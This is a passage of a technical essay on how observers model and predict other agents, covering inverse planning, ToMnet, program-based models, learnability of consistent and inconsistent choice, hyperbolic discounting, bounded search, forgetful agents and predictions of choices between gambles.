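Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between an agent and two places, A and B, which the observer thinks are equally likely goals. Going through the gap is three steps shorter than going around the wall if the agent is heading to B, but one step longer if it is heading to A. With β = 1, a route that saves n steps is eⁿ times as likely as the alternative, so the agent walks around with probability 0.73 if its goal is A and 0.05 if its goal is B. An observer who sees the agent walk around therefore concludes that the probability of A is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.05), or about 0.94. If the observer believes the agent is much less careful, with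 β = 0.2, the same walk raises the probability of A only to 0.61.

The observer predicts the agent's next action by working out what the agent would do under each goal and averaging those predictions, giving more weight to the more likely goal. As with Dennett's bar-pressing mouse, knowing the goal lets the observer adjust the prediction when the surroundings change, for instance if someone closes the gap.

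But the answer of 0.94 depends on the model of planning as much as on the walk. An agent that follows every wall it meets would have taken the same walk whichever place it was going to, so the walk is no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.5. If the real agent prefers long routes as strongly as the agent in the model prefers short ones, the probability of A falls to 0.22, and B becomes the better guess. An observer can build such biases into its model of planning only after it has found out what they are.

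Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, and told them the dot was a member of an intelligent alien species. The volunteers rated how likely each goal was at various points along the path. A version of the model with one fixed goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82, and a version in which the goal can change along the way correlated at 0.97. A crude rule, that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, but it did badly when only the earlier part of the path revealed the goal.

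These figures measure how well the model matches human guesses, not whether those guesses would be right about real aliens. If anything, the experiment shows how readily people apply a human model of planning to an agent they know nothing about. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues told the volunteers that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go. The best-fitting β was then lower, perhaps because the volunteers expected an unfamiliar process to produce more random choices. But the task was also harder in that experiment, since it asked about goals earlier in the path, and this may explain the lower β instead.

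### Learning from many agents

An observer can learn what agents tend to be like from many examples, without a hand-written model of planning. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to do this. One part of the network turns an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes its character. A second part produces a similar list from what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A third part uses both lists to predict the agent's next move. The researchers trained the network on a large number of agents so that it would need only a few observations of a new agent to predict its behavior.

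The simplest test of ToMnet shows what training contributes. Agents on a grid could go up, down, left or right, or stay put. In one population, each agent made the same move nearly every time. In another, agents mixed their moves much more evenly. If an agent has been seen going left once, the best estimate of the chance that it goes left again, calculated from the test's distributions, is 96 per cent in the repetitive population and 25 per cent in the mixed one. ToMnet learned to make nearly the best possible forecasts for whichever population it had trained on. Its forecasts were worse for agents from a different population, because they were still based on the patterns it had learned in training. When it trained on both populations together, its forecasts took both kinds of agent into account.

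In a harder test, the agents were neural networks that had learned to collect objects in a maze. Some could not see the maze, some could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. After training on 120 of these agents, ToMnet predicted the behavior of 120 others. Without being told which kind of agent it was watching, it predicted that the blind agents would walk until they hit a wall and that those with memory would explore. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right. A prediction method based on efficient routes would have treated much of this wall-following as noise.

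Rabinowitz and colleagues also moved objects while an agent was looking elsewhere. ToMnet had the whole maze as input, but it still predicted that the agent would return to where it had last seen its favourite object. ToMnet made this prediction even when no objects had moved during its training.

All 120 test agents were new individuals, but they belonged to the same three kinds as the training agents and had learned in the same way. The results therefore give little evidence of how well ToMnet would predict a new kind of agent. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) point out in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans* that the researchers also didn't compare ToMnet's predictions with those of people. Nguyen and Gonzalez's own observer is a model of human memory that stores what it has seen and gives more weight to recent and frequent events. Its predictions agreed closely with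 human ones, which makes it useful for studying people but doesn't make it accurate about unfamiliar agents.

Later systems extended ToMnet to teams. In *ToMCAT* (2025), one network predicts several types of teammate from the point of view of several types of observer. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together, so that a program can adapt to a partner it has not met. The network estimates the probability of each intention on a fixed, hand-written list, such as fetching an onion, so a partner that organises its cooking in some other way would be hard to describe. *MetaMind* (2026) argues more broadly that existing methods in this line of work need to know in advance how many agents there are and what roles they play, so they can't adapt to new partners or groups without further training.

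### Writing the agent as a program

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) returned to explicit rules, but used a language model to propose them. Its method, ROTE, gives the language model a record of what an agent has done and has it write many short Python programs that might produce the same behaviour. A program can store information about earlier events, so "patrol until you see someone, then chase them" is as easy to write as a goal. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours shorter ones, and combines the predictions of those with the highest weights.

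ROTE assumes that the agent sometimes departs from its program, so one wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. Suppose the agent departs one time in ten, and the observer watches the slot-machine program make ten decisions, two of them switches. "Switch after two losses" predicts all ten correctly, and "always stay" predicts eight. Each switch has probability 0.9 under the first program and 0.1 under the second, so the two switches together multiply the odds of the first program relative to the second by 81.

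Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where agents carried coloured blocks around, following ten hand-written scripts. It predicted their moves better than a neural network trained to copy behaviour, a language model asked directly for the next move, and AutoToM, which has a language model suggest goals and beliefs and then applies inverse planning. When people acted out the same scripts, ROTE predicted them about as well as other people did, although only 25 people made predictions, so the test could have missed a modest difference. The human predictors were still clearly better at some tasks, such as recognising that a player was patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

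The programs also worked in new surroundings. ROTE watched an agent for 20 steps and then predicted its next ten moves on a different grid without revising anything. It was less accurate than on the original grid but beat all the other methods.

How strictly the class of programs should be defined depended on the agent. Forcing every program into a fixed set of states and transitions did not reduce accuracy for the scripted agents, but looser code predicted human players better. The strict form also did significantly worse in a simulated home where language models controlled the agents. So an observer who finds that a simple machine fits one agent well can't assume that the same kind of machine will fit another.

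### Choosing a method for an unfamiliar agent

| Method | What the observer assumes | Data it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding policies from a fixed class | The true policy is in the class and the agent makes no slips | Random cases; more for a larger class | No policy survives, or the survivor fails in new conditions |
| L* | The agent has finitely many states, never acts at random and can restart | Answers to chosen sequences, and a way to find mistakes | A rare sequence leads to a state the observer never found |
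| Inverse planning | The observer knows the possible goals and how the agent plans | A few actions | High confidence in the wrong goal |
| ToMnet | The new agent resembles those in training | Many other agents, then a few episodes of this one | The observer applies the habits of a familiar kind to a new one |
| ROTE | A short program comes close to the agent's behaviour, and the language model can write it | About 20 steps in the tests on the grid | The language model never suggests the right program |

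An observer that can experiment on the agent should do so. With the slot-machine program, eleven well-chosen questions achieved more than hundreds of random cases would guarantee. An observer that can only watch must rely on assumptions, and the methods that need the least data about the new agent assume the most about it. Such strong assumptions are reasonable for a person walking through a maze but risky for an agent of unknown origin.

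*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes an observer that starts by simulating itself, then revises its model of each agent, or class of agents, according to how well its predictions turn out. This gives a poor first guess for a very unfamiliar agent, but the observer may be able to correct it quickly. With the one-in-ten error rate above, suppose the observer initially thinks it a thousand times more likely that the agent reasons as it does than that the agent follows some odd rule. If the odd rule is right on the next four decisions where the two differ, the evidence favours it by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561, which outweighs the initial thousand-to-one odds. This works only if the observer included the odd rule among the possibilities from the start.

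## Why are inconsistent agents harder to model than consistent ones?

An observer who knows that an agent is consistent can rule out most choice functions before seeing any data. With the three hotels there are 24 possible choice functions, because the agent has two possible choices from each of the three pairs and three from the full menu. Only six of them follow a ranking. With a fourth hotel there are six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4, or 20,736, choice functions. Only 24 of these follow a ranking, or one in 864.

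With more options it is easier to compare the two numbers in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, so about 22 bits pick out one of them. The same ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and it takes about 2,290 bits to pick out one choice function. (Each menu contributes the base-2 logarithm of its size.)

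### One choice, many menus

Suppose a consistent agent chooses hotel G from a menu of all ten. Removing unchosen options never changes a consistent agent's choice, so the observer knows the agent will also choose G from the 510 smaller menus that contain G. If the observer then offers the other nine hotels, the observer learns the agent's choice from another 255 menus. After nine such choices, the last between two hotels, the observer knows what the agent would choose from all 1,013 menus.

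If the agent could have any choice function, an observer who sees nine choices from different menus learns only what the agent picks from those nine menus. For each of the other 1,004 menus, every option is picked by an equal number of the choice functions that fit the observed choices. An observer who considers all choice functions equally likely can therefore only guess, and will be right about 22 per cent of the time on average, however many other menus it has seen the agent choose from.

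The same gap appears when the menus are drawn at random. By the bound for finite classes, 395 random menus are enough to learn a ranking of ten options, with the same 5 per cent error rate and 1 per cent risk as before. If the choices came from an arbitrary choice function instead, the observer would still expect to get about half of its predictions wrong after 395 menus.

These figures depend on what the observer assumes, and the observer may not be entitled to assume that an agent is consistent even when it is. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, considered how many examples a teacher needs to convey an agent's choices from pairs. If the student assumes the agent follows a ranking of ten options, nine examples are enough, because the teacher can show that the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on. But if the student thinks the agent might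 depart from its ranking on a single pair, the teacher must go through all 45 pairs, because any pair left out could be the exception. Checking that the agent is consistent also requires seeing all 45 pairs.

The student needs to do this extra work only to be certain. If all pairs come up equally often, a student who ignores the possible exception will be wrong at most once in 45 predictions. Small departures from a ranking therefore matter little to an observer who can tolerate some errors.

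### Kalai's theorem

Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved that the number of examples an observer needs to learn a consistent agent's choices grows at most in proportion to the number of options, N, for a given error rate and a given risk of exceeding it. The bound for finite classes is slightly weaker because it depends on the logarithm of the number of possible rankings, which grows like N log N.

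A sharper estimate uses the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which a hypothesis class can fit every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. An observer learns nothing about an unseen case from the others in such a set, because some policy in the class fits the record with either answer. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, give the number of examples needed as roughly proportional to

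(VC + ln(1/δ))/ε

where VC is the dimension, and ε and δ are again the tolerated error rate and risk.

For choices from pairs, we can find the dimension of the class of rankings by drawing a point for each option and a line for each pair the agent has faced. N lines between N points always form at least one loop, and no ranking fits choices that go round a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Rankings therefore can't produce every pattern of answers to any set of N pairs. But N − 1 lines can join all the points without forming a loop, and then every pattern of answers fits some ranking. The dimension is therefore N − 1, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to N. Kalai's theorem also covers larger menus. For these he used a related measure, the P dimension, which is based on marking one option on each menu and recording whether the agent takes it.

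Kalai also proved that the class of rankings is optimal for learning among all classes that stay the same when the options are relabeled. This means that if the class contains an agent that treats A, B and C in a certain way, it must also contain one that treats B, C and A in that way. The observer therefore has no idea in advance which options are attractive.

No such class can do much better, because ten options can be split into five separate pairs. For any policy in the class, swapping the names of the two options in one pair reverses the agent's choice from that pair and leaves its choices from the other four unchanged. Swapping names in different combinations of pairs produces all 32 patterns of answers, and the class contains a policy for each. The same construction works for any N, so every class of this kind has a dimension of at least about N/2, whether or not its agents are consistent.

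"Optimal" here refers to the rate of growth, so a class of inconsistent agents can still be easier to learn by a constant factor. For example, if an observer knows that an agent's pairwise choices among three hotels form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse), one choice reveals the other two. Learning a consistent agent's ranking of the three hotels takes at least two choices.

The theorem fails without the condition on labels. For example, a class might contain only the policy "take the cheapest hotel, but take the most expensive if any hotel on the menu has a beach". An agent with this policy is inconsistent, but the observer can predict it without any data. Most real observers have some knowledge of this kind. They know at least that few travellers look for the dirtiest room.

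### Consistent agents that are too flexible to learn

Consistency stops helping when the number of options is unlimited, because the number of separate pairs is then unlimited too. Basu and Echenique point out that the class of all rankings of the real numbers has infinite VC dimension. An observer who sees an agent choose between 3 and 8, then between 5 and 12, learns nothing about how it would choose between 6 and 9. To predict that choice, the observer needs a further rule connecting the value of one number to the value of another.

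Basu and Echenique measured how well three such rules work for choices between bets. A bet pays a set amount in each state of the world, for example a different sum for each horse that might win a race. They assumed the agent values money in proportion to its amount, and asked how much an observer would need to see to learn the agent's beliefs about the states.

An agent that maximises expected utility gives each state a probability and prefers the bet with the higher average payoff. Some people's choices don't fit this rule. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely.

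The other two rules allow for such choices. Under max–min expected utility, the agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the one that is worst for that bet. If anywhere from none to two thirds of the balls could be black, the bet on black is worth nothing in the worst case, and the bet on red is worth a third of the prize. The bet on "black or yellow" is worth two thirds of the prize, and the bet on "red or yellow" is worth only a third. Under Choquet expected utility, the agent gives a weight to every set of states, and the weight of two non-overlapping sets combined need not equal the sum of their separate weights.

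| Rule the agent follows | VC dimension with 10 states | VC dimension with 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | at least 252 | at least 184,756 |
| Max–min expected utility | infinite | infinite |

The dimension for expected utility equals the number of states, because the observer only has to learn one probability for each. The dimension for Choquet expected utility, which gives each set of states its own weight, grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten states form 1,024 sets.

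Max–min expected utility has infinite dimension when there are three or more states. With three states, each assignment of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the agent's range of probabilities is a region inside it. Suppose the region is round. A choice between a bet and a fixed sum can depend on a tiny stretch of the region's edge. Cutting a sliver off that stretch reverses the choice without affecting choices that depend on other parts of the edge. A round edge has room for any number of these slivers. With only two states, the triangle becomes a line and the region has two ends, so the dimension drops to 2.

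All three kinds of agent are consistent, since each ranks the bets by a single number. But max–min agents are impossible to learn in the sense of Kalai's theorem, because no number of examples is enough for every way the choices might come up. An observer can avoid this problem by assuming more, for instance that the region has at most a certain number of corners, which makes the dimension finite. An observer who knows exactly how the choices come up may also do better.

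Consistency therefore makes an agent easy to learn when the same few options appear on many menus. When the options are numerous or unlimited, the observer depends more on whatever else it knows about how the agent values them.

### Agents with several rankings

We can describe an inconsistent agent by giving it several rankings and letting it use different ones on different menus. Kalai and colleagues measured how far an agent is from consistency by the smallest number of rankings needed to explain its choices this way. The diner who orders steak only when frog's legs are on the menu needs two rankings.

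N − 1 rankings are enough to account for the choices of any agent with N options. Let b be any option the agent does not take from the full menu. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. When the agent takes something other than b, the ranking headed by that option accounts for the choice. When the agent takes b, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by the missing option has b as the best of what remains. Kalai and colleagues also proved that the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero as N grows. A typical choice function therefore needs almost as many rankings as there are options, so the rankings do nothing to explain the agent's choices.

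An agent that follows only a few rankings is often easier to learn, but not always. With ten options, it takes about 44 bits to specify two rankings. If the agent uses one ranking whenever a particular dish is on the menu and the other whenever it isn't, the observer needs only three or four more bits to identify the dish, or about 47 in total. But if the agent may apply either ranking to any menu, without a pattern, the observer may need another bit for each of the 1,013 menus, or up to 1,057 in total. Most of those bits specify when the agent uses each ranking. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their measure, noting that their explanation of the diner is attractive partly because it is so easy to describe when he uses each ranking.

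### Committees and crowds

Some agents consist of several parts. The standard example is a committee that votes by majority between two options at a time. It can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if every member is consistent. Salant notes that the same mathematics describes one person who weighs several criteria and takes whichever option wins on more than half of them.

A traveller of this kind could make the same choices between pairs of hotels as the cycler. The hotels rank A, B, C by stars and B, C, A by price, cheapest first. If they rank C, A, B by distance from the sea, then A beats B on stars and distance, B beats C on stars and price, and C beats A on price and distance.

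A committee's choices are hard to learn exactly. Suppose an observer has seen a committee of three choose from every pair of options numbered 1 to 5, except 1 and 5, and it always chose the lower number. The observer would surely predict that it will choose 1 over 5. But if one member ranks the options in numerical order, another moves 5 to the top of that order, and the third moves 1 to the bottom, the committee will choose 5 by two votes to one. Salant shows that in the worst case, an observer must see every pair to learn the choices of even a three-member committee. With ten options, that means 45 choices. An observer who could see how each member votes would need at most 27 well-chosen votes, nine for each ranking.

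The difference is larger when a new option is added. A teacher can place an eleventh option in a known ranking of ten by showing at most two choices, one against each of its neighbours. If the agent is a committee of three, the teacher may have to show the choice between the new option and each of the other ten.

Yet if an observer accepts a small error rate, the number of random examples needed to learn a committee of three grows only in proportion to the number of options, as it does for a single ranking. This is because three rankings can produce relatively few patterns of choices. With 100 options, describing three rankings takes at most about 1,575 bits, while describing arbitrary choices from all pairs could take 4,950. For a committee of r members, the number of examples needed per option grows at least in proportion to r and no faster than r² log r.

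This advantage disappears when the committee is large enough. Salant cites a theorem by David McGarvey that such a committee can produce any pattern of choices from pairs. Someone who knows only that a large group votes by majority therefore knows nothing about how it will vote on the remaining pairs.

In *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, an earlier version of his paper, Kalai (2001) conjectured that choice functions that truly combine the individual choices of a large society are never learnable. Choice functions are learnable in this sense if the number of examples needed to learn them grows no faster than some fixed power of N, the number of options. McGarvey's theorem supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because an observer could always look at all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of options. Kalai's conjecture covers menus of every size, which soon become too numerous to check, since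 even twenty options form more than a million menus.

Size alone doesn't make a group unpredictable, though. Salant proved that if the majority in every vote exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin, the number of examples needed per option depends on the margin and not on the number of members. A small random sample of such a society usually votes as the whole society does, so the society behaves much like a small committee. Salant's bound on the number of examples is about 200 times as high when the narrowest votes are 51 to 49 as when they are 60 to 40.

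Even if an observer has found the right narrow class of policies for every part of an agent, the agent as a whole may fall outside that class. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows this for consistent parts. If there are at least three options, any way of combining the parts' rankings that meets certain natural conditions, and doesn't simply obey one part, will sometimes produce choices that fit no ranking. Kalai's *On the Arrow property* (2001) proved a similar result, in a very general setting, for inconsistent parts whose policies come from a restricted class that stays the same when the options are relabelled.

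### Is everyone consistent under some description?

A sceptic could object that the comparison between consistent and inconsistent agents is meaningless, because any behaviour maximises some utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) if the outcomes are described in enough detail. For example, the cycler might value "A when the alternative is B" above "B when the alternative is A", and so on for each menu. No outcome then appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict.

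This is true, but such a description turns ten hotels into 5,110 outcomes, one for each hotel on each menu that contains it. Rankings of these outcomes can reproduce every choice function on the original hotels. The observer can now call every agent consistent, but it again needs 2,290 bits to specify an agent's choices, and it can't use a choice from one menu to predict the choice from another. Basu and Echenique would say that no answers to any questionnaire could count against the theory.

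Finer descriptions don't always require so many bits. Kalai and colleagues discuss Sen's example of a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake because she doesn't want to look greedy. Her choices are inconsistent if the slices are described only by size. If each slice is described by its size and by whether it is the largest on the plate, her choices fit a ranking that puts every "largest on the plate" outcome at the bottom. Ten slices give at most 20 such outcomes, and ranking them takes about 61 bits, more than the 22 for slices described by size alone but far fewer than 2,290.

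The new description works because the same outcomes appear on many plates. After seeing the guest leave the largest slice a few times, an observer can predict that she will leave the largest slice on a new plate. The observer couldn't predict this if the description of each outcome included the whole menu, because no outcome would then appear on two different plates. An observer can therefore judge a redescription by how many policies it leaves possible.

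However the agent is described, consistency only relates its choices to one another. An observer who knows only that an agent ranks ten hotels has a one-in-ten chance of predicting which hotel it would choose from all ten, the same as for an agent with an arbitrary choice function. To do better, the observer has to know something about what the agent likes.

### Inconsistent agents that are easy to learn

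The count of choice functions compares consistent agents with agents the observer knows nothing about, but an observer knows something about most inconsistent agents. If the observer knows the kind of inconsistency, there may be no more possible policies than there are rankings.

Suppose an observer knows that the tea-party guest takes the second-best slice by her own ranking, but doesn't know the ranking. She is inconsistent, because taking away the best slice changes her choice. Yet there is exactly one such policy for each ranking, so with ten slices the observer needs 22 bits, the same as for a guest who takes the best slice. Seeing her choose from nine well-chosen pairs is again enough, since she takes the lower-ranked slice from any pair. Similarly, relabelling the hotels in the three-hotel cycler's choices gives six different policies, the same as the number of rankings of three hotels.

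The number of rankings needed to explain an agent's choices is a poor guide to how hard the agent is to model. Kalai and colleagues proved that an agent that always picks its second-best option from a set of N needs log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is four for ten options. They also considered a voter who arranges the candidates from left to right and always picks the middle one, on menus with an odd number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, this voter needs more than 9,400 rankings, close to the maximum of 9,999 for any choice function. But the observer only has to learn the left-to-right order. Reversing that order doesn't change the voter's choices, so there are half as many of these voters as there are rankings.

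| Agent with ten options | Consistent? | Rankings needed to explain it | Bits needed to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | Yes | 1 | 22 |
| Takes the second-best option | No | 4 | 22 |
| Uses one ranking if a certain dish is on the menu, another if not | Usually not | At most 2 | At most 47 |
| Uses either of two rankings on any menu, without a pattern | Usually not | At most 2 | At most 1,057 |
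| Has an arbitrary choice function | Almost never | At most 9 | 2,290 |

Economists have proposed many models of agents that depart systematically from a ranking. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, showed that most of these models fit a share of all choice functions that shrinks to zero as the number of options grows. For most of the models, an agent who fits the model on a set of options also fits it on every subset of it. Adding options gives an arbitrary choice function more small sets on which it can violate the model.

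In the simplest case, an agent is consistent if its choices fit a ranking of the options. Of the 24 possible choice functions on three options, 6 fit a ranking, so a random one has a one-in-four chance of doing so. Thirty options can be split into ten separate groups of three, and a consistent agent's choices must fit a ranking within every group. A random choice function has a (1/4)¹⁰ chance of meeting this requirement, or about one in a million, and the other menus constrain it further.

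This result supports the view that orderly inconsistency is a strong assumption, but a rare kind of agent isn't necessarily easy to learn. The difficulty depends on how many policies remain possible, not on their share of all policies. Agents that switch between two rankings without a pattern make up at most one in 2¹²³³ of the choice functions on ten options, yet there are so many of them that an observer may still need about 1,000 bits to identify one.

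This number can easily grow too large in models of limited attention, where the agent has a fixed ranking but may overlook some options, and takes the best of those it notices. If the observer doesn't limit what the agent might overlook, the model fits any set of choices, because the agent may have noticed only the option it took. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) uses constraint programming, an automated search method, to fit limited-attention and other models to choice data. It assesses both how much each model explains and how permissive it is. Both are necessary because a permissive model can match every past choice and still not help predict the next one.

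An observer doesn't have to know in advance which orderly rule the agent follows. Suppose it has a list of 1,000 possible rules, each of which, like "take the second-best", leaves a ranking of ten options to learn. The list adds ten bits to the 22 needed to specify the ranking, and raises the bound on the number of random menus from 395 to 533. Covering many kinds of orderly inconsistency therefore takes little extra data, provided the agent's kind is on the list. If it isn't, the observer must add more rules or use a broader class, and the data it needs can rise towards the amount needed for an arbitrary choice function.

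## When is an inconsistent agent still predictable?

Much human inconsistency seems to follow rules that an observer could learn. In one well-studied case, a person plans to wait for a larger reward but, when the time comes, takes a smaller one that arrives sooner.

### A preference that reverses on schedule

Someone can choose $100 on 1 July or $110 on 2 July. Suppose that on any given day each payment is worth this much to her:

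value = amount / (1 + kd)

Here d is the number of days until the payment, and k sets how strongly she discounts delay. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. The value falls steeply over the first few days and then more and more slowly. With k = 1, her choice depends on when she makes it.

| Days until 1 July | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
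| 15 | 6.25 | 6.47 | $110 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 10.00 | Either |
| 5 | 16.67 | 15.71 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 55.00 | $100 |

She is inconsistent if we describe the payments by amount and date, because her choice changes while the options stay the same, but one ranking fits all her choices if we describe them by amount and delay. As with the guest who avoids the largest slice of cake, the better description adds only one feature, so the observer can still use one choice to learn about the next.

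The observer can also work out when she will switch. Call the smaller amount S, the larger L, and the gap between them g days. The two values are equal when the smaller payment is this many days away:

Sg/(L − S) − 1/k

For the July payments this is 10 − 1, or 9 days. An observer who has seen her switch 9 days ahead can conclude that k = 1 and predict her choices between other payments. If she can have $50 on one date or $60 three days later, she should switch 14 days before the first date. Someone with k below 0.1 would always wait for the $110.

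An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage per day never reverses its preference, because each passing day raises the value of both rewards in the same proportion. An observer who assumes this kind of discounting and sees her choose $110 in early June will wrongly expect her to choose it on 1 July too.

An observer that assumes she has a fixed ranking and treats the reversal as random error also predicts badly. Suppose it asks her about the July payments every day from 18 days before 1 July through 1 July, leaving out the day of the tie. She chooses $110 nine times and $100 nine times, so the observer's best fit is that she is indifferent between them. It then forecasts even odds every time and gets a Brier score of 0.5, while an observer that knows her rule scores 0.

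### Giving in to temptation and planning around it

An agent that plans several steps ahead also has to predict its own later choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. The naive kind assumes that its later self will value things as it does now. The sophisticated kind knows that its preferences will reverse and plans for it.

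In the main example, two people walk across a grid to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Beth has similar preferences but goes to the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

We can see why with some invented numbers. Let k = 1, with delay measured in steps, and let doughnuts be worth 10 on arrival and the café 20. The doughnut shop is six steps away, and the café is nine steps away by the short route and eleven by the long one. At the start, the doughnuts have a discounted value of 10/7, or 1.43, and the café by the short route has one of 20/10, or 2, so Alice sets off for the café by that route. After five steps, the doughnuts are one step away and worth 5, while the café is four steps away and worth 4, so she goes in for a doughnut.

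Beth foresees that the short route would lead her to the doughnuts, worth 1.43. The long route leads to the café, worth 20/12, or 1.67, so she takes the long route. If it were 14 steps instead of 11, the café would be worth only 1.33, and she would walk straight to the doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues extended the inverse planning of Baker and colleagues to infer what kind of agent took a given path. Their observer considers many possible agents rather than only possible goals. Each agent has its own tastes, beliefs, discount rate, level of noise and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting). Alice's path fits a naive agent only if the café is worth somewhat more than the doughnuts. With the numbers above, the café must be worth more than 14.3, or she would not have set off for it, and less than 25, or she would not have given in to the doughnuts.

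Different explanations of the same path can lead to different predictions. On a day when the doughnut shop is closed, the observer should expect Beth to take the short route if she was avoiding temptation, but the long route again if she just likes a long walk. In another version of the example, Beth may have been heading to a noodle shop that she mistakenly thought was open. The observer should then expect her to change her route once she learns it is closed.

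Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgements. The 120 people who were shown earlier walks suggesting a liking for the café gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Another 71 people, who saw no earlier walks, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the paths only if the café's value falls in a narrow range.

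In the last experiment, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may be evenly split. A model that allowed only for noise inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and had gone to the café by mistake, so its predictions of later choices were vague. The experiments compare the model's inferences with people's judgements about an invented character, and don't test whether it can predict real choices or recover anyone's true preferences.

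### Agents that stop searching early

In most noise models, including the one Baker and colleagues used, worse mistakes are less likely, but the difficulty of finding the best option has no effect. A chess player may always spot a checkmate in one move and always miss a checkmate in six moves, even though both win the game. A noise model based only on the value of each move predicts the same error rate for both.

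*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead assumes that the agent searches properly but stops after a certain amount of work, its budget. The observer works out what an agent with each budget would do and gives more weight to the budgets that match the agent's actions. Predicting for many budgets takes little extra computing if the search improves its answer step by step. A search that looks 20 moves ahead has already looked one, two and five moves ahead, so the observer gets the predictions for all the smaller budgets from a single run.

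They first tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The observer didn't know how far ahead each agent looked or how much it valued each exit. The observer predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a noise model. But the agents were built to search exactly as the observer assumed, so the result shows how much the right model can help when it is available.

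The gains were much smaller with real people. In online chess games, the method predicted 44.17 per cent of moves when it fitted a budget to each level of player. A rival method, which fitted how far players' search departs from their first instincts, predicted 43.77 per cent, and a network that imitated human moves without search predicted 42.06 per cent. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, fitting a budget gave no clear improvement over simpler models. The fitted budgets still made sense, since in chess they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move.

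### Agents that forget

An agent can also look irrational because it acts sensibly on a faulty memory. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward. At every step, the agent has a fixed chance of losing each of its memories of the object. It plans as well as it can with the memories it has left.

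With perfect memory, the agent looks at the object once and walks to the correct arm. When each memory has a 40 per cent chance of being lost at each step, a single memory lasts four steps only 13 per cent of the time, so the agent stays to look several times. If it looks five times in a row and then walks four steps, it still has at least one memory 27 per cent of the time. When the chance of loss is 70 per cent, the agent often sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. An agent that forgets everything at once doesn't look and picks an arm at random.

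An observer who expected efficient routes would see the trips back as mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' observer keeps guesses about the agent's rate of forgetting and what the agent currently remembers, and updates both after every move. After 100 steps, its estimate of the rate was off by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, the observer was slow to distinguish a rate of 0.4 from 0.6 because the two often lead to the same moves.

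This observer already knew the maze and how the agents forgot, so it only had to estimate how fast they forgot. Zhu and colleagues didn't test it on people, whose memories fail in more complicated ways. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) found that work on identifying irrational agents is still limited. An observer who doesn't know whether an agent is forgetful, impatient or short-sighted has to consider all three, and some behaviour will fit more than one of them.

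### Predicting choices between gambles

The largest tests with real people have used gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected online participants' choices on more than 13,000 pairs of gambles. They trained a series of neural networks on these choices. The most constrained networks had to follow existing theories, such as one in which people attach a fixed value to each payoff and a fixed weight to each probability. The least constrained could use any feature of both gambles.

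The least constrained network fitted best. According to the review *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the older theories left much of the variation in choices unexplained even after the researchers had tuned them to the data. Peterson and colleagues' theory mixes several older ones, and the mixture depends on details of the gambles, such as their largest and smallest payoffs.

Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, reached a similar conclusion from people's explanations of their choices. The reasons people gave varied more from problem to problem than from person to person. An observer may therefore learn more about someone's next choice from the gambles on offer than from who is choosing.

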